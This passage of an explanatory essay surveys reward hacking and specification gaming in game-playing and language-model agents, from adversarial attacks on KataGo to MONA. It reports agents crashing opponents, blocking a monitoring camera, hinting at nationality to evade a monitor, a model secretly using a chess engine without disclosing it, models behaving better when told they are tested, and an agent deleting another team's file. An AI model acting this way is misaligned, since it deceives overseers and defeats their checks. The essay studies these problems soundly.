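People can exploit it too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make winning hopeless. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone advantage when he became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, in July 2026 (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

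KataGo's score term doesn't explain the weakness, because people have used the same attack against Leela Zero, which learned only from wins and losses. Training would have penalised both programs for losing their rings, but they seldom met this attack in self-play. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) considers self-play a likely cause. An agent that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions, so training may never correct its misjudgements.

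In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against KataGo and against two other defences. In one, an agent and its adversary took turns improving over nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness.

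| Defence | Simulations per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. Another learned a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move.

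The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR AI, reports that the adversary that won 65% against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of its games against 512 simulations per move but only 4% against 4,096.

In August 2026, KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than earlier ones, according to KataGo's training site. There appears to be no published test of the ring attack on them. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was weaker, but it lost to the attack, so the switch may not have solved the problem.

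A different reward wouldn't repair this weakness, since the agent already gets −1 when it loses a ring and the game. The agent needs to train against a wider range of opponents. Tseng and colleagues think training against enough different attacks might work, but finding new attacks takes much more computing than learning to defend against them, 18 times as much in their nine rounds. They also suggest training a varied population of agents.

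### Seven players

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. Nobody can get far alone, so players support one another's armies, but they often betray their allies later. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to judge one another's intentions from their moves.

The theoretical guarantee for self-play doesn't apply to games that involve cooperation, because a good move depends on how the other players cooperate. The 2022 Diplomacy paper gives the example of agents that learn from scratch to play a cooperative game in which they can send any messages they like. They would almost certainly not end up speaking English, so they might understand one another perfectly and still be useless partners for a person.

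*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human games or shaped rewards. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in the full seven-player game its results depended on the other players. A single agent trained on human games lost by a wide margin against six copies of DORA. But a single DORA playing against six agents trained on human games did no better than average, which is about a seventh of the available score.

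DORA had therefore learned a style of play that worked very well in games with copies of itself but differed greatly from human play. More self-play would not necessarily have made its style more human.

Changing the training partners can help. For the 2022 paper, researchers trained an agent called Diplodocus by self-play while keeping its policy close to human play. In a 200-game tournament with people, including experts, two versions of the agent each had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

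### Private conventions

The card game Hanabi is fully cooperative, and players earn a shared score instead of winning. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and they give one another limited hints about what to play. They try to complete five stacks of five cards, for a maximum score of 25.

Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that says "blue" to tell its partner to play the leftmost card. This works well with a partner from the same training run, but a stranger would look for blue cards.

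*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows the problem in a tiny version of Hanabi. One player sees which of two hands the game has dealt and must signal it with one of two actions. Either action can stand for either hand, as long as the players agree. Across 30 self-play runs from different random starting points, some runs settled on one convention and some on the other. Agents with different conventions failed when they played together, even though all had learned to get the highest score with their usual partners.

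Researchers measure this problem by cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. One method of reducing it, Other-Play, randomly swaps the names of the colours between partners during training, so that a special meaning for "blue" is no use. But *Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) notes that agents can still invent private conventions, for example by using a hint of any colour to request a particular move. A later method, off-belief learning, trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if the other players had chosen them without any convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares the two in three-player Hanabi:

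| Method | Score with copies of itself | Score with agents from other runs | Score with a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

A designer who tested agents only with copies of themselves would choose Other-Play, which scores about 3.5 points more than the other method in that test but about 3 points less with agents from other runs. Neither method did well with the bot that imitates people, because avoiding private conventions doesn't teach an agent the ones people use.

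*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) addresses this by specifying the partners in the objective. The researchers ask AI coding agents to write programs that play Hanabi, and give them all the same conventions. Each program's main score comes from games with independently written programs that follow those conventions but may differ in tactics and risk-taking. In the instructions, the researchers warn the coding agents that the program with the best self-play score may not be the best partner for the others.

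## What if the agent wins in a way its designers did not intend?

A training program can reward only what it records as a win, which is a proxy for winning fairly. In chess the record is usually accurate, because the program allows only legal moves and a few lines of code can detect checkmate. But a program may also record a win when the opponent crashes or stops responding, and the agent then gets the same +1 as it would for playing well.

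An agent can more easily win unfairly in a complicated game. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that even in *StarCraft*, where winning is fairly well defined, people may assume unstated limits, such as a cap on actions per minute. An agent that wins through inhuman speed still earns its reward, but whether it won fairly depends on those unstated limits.

Because AlphaZero was rewarded only for the result, it was free to give up pieces that experts would have kept. The same kind of reward leaves an agent free to exploit a fault in the software, and the incentive is strongest when fair play rarely wins. Suppose fair play wins 1% of games against a strong opponent, while a trick that crashes the opponent wins 10%. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average reward is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 for fair play and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for the trick. Training will favour the trick,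 even though it usually fails.

### Crashes and bugs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of this kind from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms make many slightly altered copies of a program, keep the ones that score best and repeat the process, so the score serves as a reward.

One story comes from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe competition on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network that could choose squares extremely far from the rest of the game. The network evolved to do this straight away, and it won many matches because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

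On an infinite board, a distant square is arguably a legal move, though Lehman and colleagues call such moves non-existent. A tournament also has to handle a player that stops responding. But the move worked only because of how the other students' programs stored the board, and it would have wasted a turn against a program that kept a list of occupied squares.

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to train networks to play Atari video games. It rewarded them for the game's score rather than for winning, so they already had a proxy reward, like the boat in CoastRunners. In *Q\*bert*, the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. One network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't identify, the game did not advance to the second level. The platforms blinked and the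 score climbed to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best was around 24,000, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

The network could not trigger the bug reliably. It got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. Its average score of about 263,000 is therefore not typical of either the low-scoring games or the games where it triggered the bug.

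Another *Q\*bert* network found a trick that is harder to classify. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the network lost a life each time but earned enough points to gain a new one, so it could repeat the cycle. Lehman and colleagues say that the game failed to count the lost life. If the first account is right, the network didn't exploit a bug, and the game's designers had simply awarded too many points for killing the enemy relative to the loss of a life.

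### Surfing on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, ramps and boxes. Agents could move the ramps and boxes and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. The researchers gave no reward for using objects, but the two teams kept finding new ways to use them against each other:

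| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
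| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected no new strategies after the agents learned to lock the ramps, but the agents then learned to ride boxes, which the researchers call surfing. This was possible because agents could push themselves along even when they were off the ground. If an agent stood on a box and gripped it, the push moved the box as well. A person could not move a box this way, just as a driver cannot move a car by pushing on the dashboard.

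Baker and colleagues report surfing as one of six stages of strategy, not as a fault. They did penalize agents that strayed too far outside the play area, giving them −10, ten times the reward at stake in a single step. Realism had little to do with this choice, since running away is physically possible and surfing isn't. They wanted to know whether competition would produce increasingly elaborate tool use, and surfing was a good example of that. Someone training a real robot would have had to treat surfing as a bug, because it would fail on a real box.

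### Cheating or ingenuity?

Lehman and colleagues separate exploits from what they call legitimate solutions, which go beyond the experimenter's expectations without subverting the experimenter's intent or using a hidden bug. This standard leaves the decision to the designer, and two very similar tricks can be classified differently.

In one experiment, researchers wanted simulated creatures to jump. To stop tall creatures from scoring well by standing still, they measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy top, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. In another experiment, researchers looked for the fastest way a six-legged robot could walk with each possible amount of foot contact, including none. They thought zero contact was impossible, but evolution found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and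 walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count the toppling pole as an exploit and the elbow walk as a legitimate solution.

Both creatures did what the measure rewarded. The first team wanted jumping and didn't get it, while the second wanted a wide variety of walks and got one more than expected. Neither score reflects this difference, so an algorithm that uses only the score can't distinguish an exploit from an invention.

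Designers can check whether the strategy still works after they fix the software, or against an opponent with different software, instead of relying on their feelings about each case. AlphaZero's sacrifices would pass because they depend only on the rules of chess, but the distant tic-tac-toe move would fail. Surfing would also fail if designers changed how agents push themselves along, though the earlier use of ramps and boxes would still work.

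Designers can usually block an exploit once they have found it. For example, a racing designer can disqualify drivers for ramming. While developing the video game NERO, a team found that its evolving robots had learned to wiggle up vertical walls instead of walking around them. The team fixed the bug, and the robots went back to walking around the walls. But one repair may not be enough. In a project on arrangements of carbon atoms, evolution put all the atoms at the same point in space, an arrangement that scored very well under the physicists' energy model. The physicists corrected the model, evolution found a result that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

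### Language models told to win at chess

People can now also give a game to a language model, a program trained mainly on text, by describing the goal in a written instruction called a prompt. Hoang (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, repeating an earlier experiment by Dean Valentine. Hoang told the model in the prompt that it was being evaluated on its "ability to play chess" against one of the best chess programs, and that only a win would score. The model could also run commands on a computer that gave it access to a strong chess engine, which Hoang didn't mention in the prompt.

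Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition requiring the judgements and decisions to come from the model's own thinking. The definition did not mention engines. In five new games, Astra read the definition, did not use the engine and lost every time.

To find the smallest change that would work, Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each and tested the five most promising in ten new games:

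| Change to the prompt | Games in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" becomes "your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| Definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The samples are small, so five games without the engine are compatible with a true rate of engine use as high as 45%. That is still far below 20 out of 20, and several wordings had a similar effect.

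Hoang concludes that the original instruction was ambiguous. Astra's developers had trained it to use tools, so it could reasonably have taken its "ability" to include the tools around it. Failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking a stated one. But Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player chooses its own moves.

Brendan Long replied in a comment on the post that a system which needs such precise instructions is dangerous. Hoang could try dozens of wordings to see which worked, but someone using the model for a real task has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

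Both points seem right. The results are good evidence that Astra wasn't set on winning at any cost, because it accepted near-certain defeat once the rule was clear. They are also good evidence that it didn't infer a rule most chess players would have taken for granted. Its silence about the engine fits less well with the idea that the rule was ambiguous, since a player who thought engines were allowed might be expected to mention using one, though it might not if it thought this was unremarkable.

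Other tests suggest that ambiguity explains only part of this behaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. It also reports that models sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while referring to those instructions in their written reasoning.

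### A goal in a prompt is not a reward

Astra read in its prompt that a win would score 1, but it did not learn from the results, so a win did not make it more likely to use the engine in the next game. A numerical reward did change the behaviour of the hide-and-seek agents, which had no instructions to misread.

The chess games therefore don't show what happens when somebody trains a model only to win at chess. Astra turned to the engine because of its earlier training, which used other tasks and rewards that the experiment did not examine. *Your AIs don't do what you want* argues that a prompted model only appears to pursue the stated objective, and instead follows a policy that training selected for scoring well with graders. This is plausible, because developers do train models on tasks where a program checks the result, such as whether code passes its tests. But Hoang's experiment can't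 distinguish this from the simpler explanation that Astra had learned to use whatever tools it finds.

### Do newer models cheat less?

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were much less likely to cheat. They based this on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of tests from the AI safety company Gray Swan. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scoring, crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

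OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan's figures differ widely between companies, so being new is not enough to make a model honest.

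A low rate in a test may also overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in an experiment, but 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Measured rates also depend heavily on the choice of test. Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time in peralice's own benchmark, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's.

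Much simpler programs have also evolved to behave differently in tests. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves there, while still copying themselves as usual outside the test.

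### Judging the steps

If a recorded result can mislead, a designer could instead reward each step based on whether it looks sensible. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this approach in general in a post for the research organisation Ought (2022). They point out that people often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

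Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for judging an agent's process instead of its results. Judging the process can work even when results arrive too late to learn from, as with a thirty-year forecast, and an agent has no reason to fake a result that earns no reward. The first reason hardly applies to games, which finish quickly and can be repeated millions of times, but the second does. A judge who examined each move in the five-in-a-row competition would have seen no point in a mark placed billions of squares away.

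They concede that training a whole system on results could almost always do better on any single measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole have replaced ones made of separately designed parts. Similarly, AlphaGo's network trained to win was much stronger than the one trained to imitate experts.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method that rewards judged steps, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to increase its whole return, including later rewards. Under MONA, the agent learns to increase only:

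R₁ + A

R₁ is the immediate reward, and A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that would earn reward later, because later rewards don't count towards the present choice.

The simplest of the team's three experiments was a small grid game. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn 2. This increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the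 camera, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

In the other two experiments, the researchers trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. One task was to write tests for code and then write code that passed them. The first step earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

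The last task was to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalties but still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without that information.

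These results are strong evidence that MONA can remove tricks that need several steps, because both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead the agent optimised. But the researchers built all three tasks to contain such a trick. In the grid game, they also calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended, and a designer who had that policy wouldn't need to train another.

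MONA doesn't help when an agent can exploit the reward in a single step. In the coding task, a model could still earn full marks by writing code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Similarly, if the distant tic-tac-toe move crashes the opponent at once, the agent is rewarded immediately for winning and will learn the move unless the judge's disapproval outweighs that reward.

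### The judge's limits

An overseer's approval is also a proxy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look promising. Language models rewarded according to human ratings already learn to tell people what they want to hear.

Basing a judge's approval on results could expose the judge's mistakes, but it also brings back the original problem. In another test on the loan task, the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model did with the rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. Approval therefore has to be independent of results, so a judge who overvalues queens will keep doing so no matter how many games the agent loses.

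In chess, where every reward before the last move is 0, a MONA agent would learn almost entirely from the judge. It could still become stronger than the judge, because recognising a good plan is easier than thinking of one. The judge can also get help from, for example, a team of researchers or a prediction market. But the agent would have no reason to learn a sacrifice if the judge could not see its point. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder, would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA. Surfing would probably disappear too, since few judges would see why a seeker should drag a box to a locked ramp.

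The move was good because the reward in Go accurately records who won. When the record may be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or an exploit, and people may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they think exploits do limited harm. They advise developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it. They also warn against penalising an agent in ordinary training when a monitor flags its behaviour, because the agent may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it, as with the loan applications.

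One reply to Ought's post suggested that people's limited time might be better spent specifying the result more carefully than supervising complicated processes. For the five-in-a-row competition, that could have meant adding one rule, such as a limit on how far a new mark can be from the existing ones.
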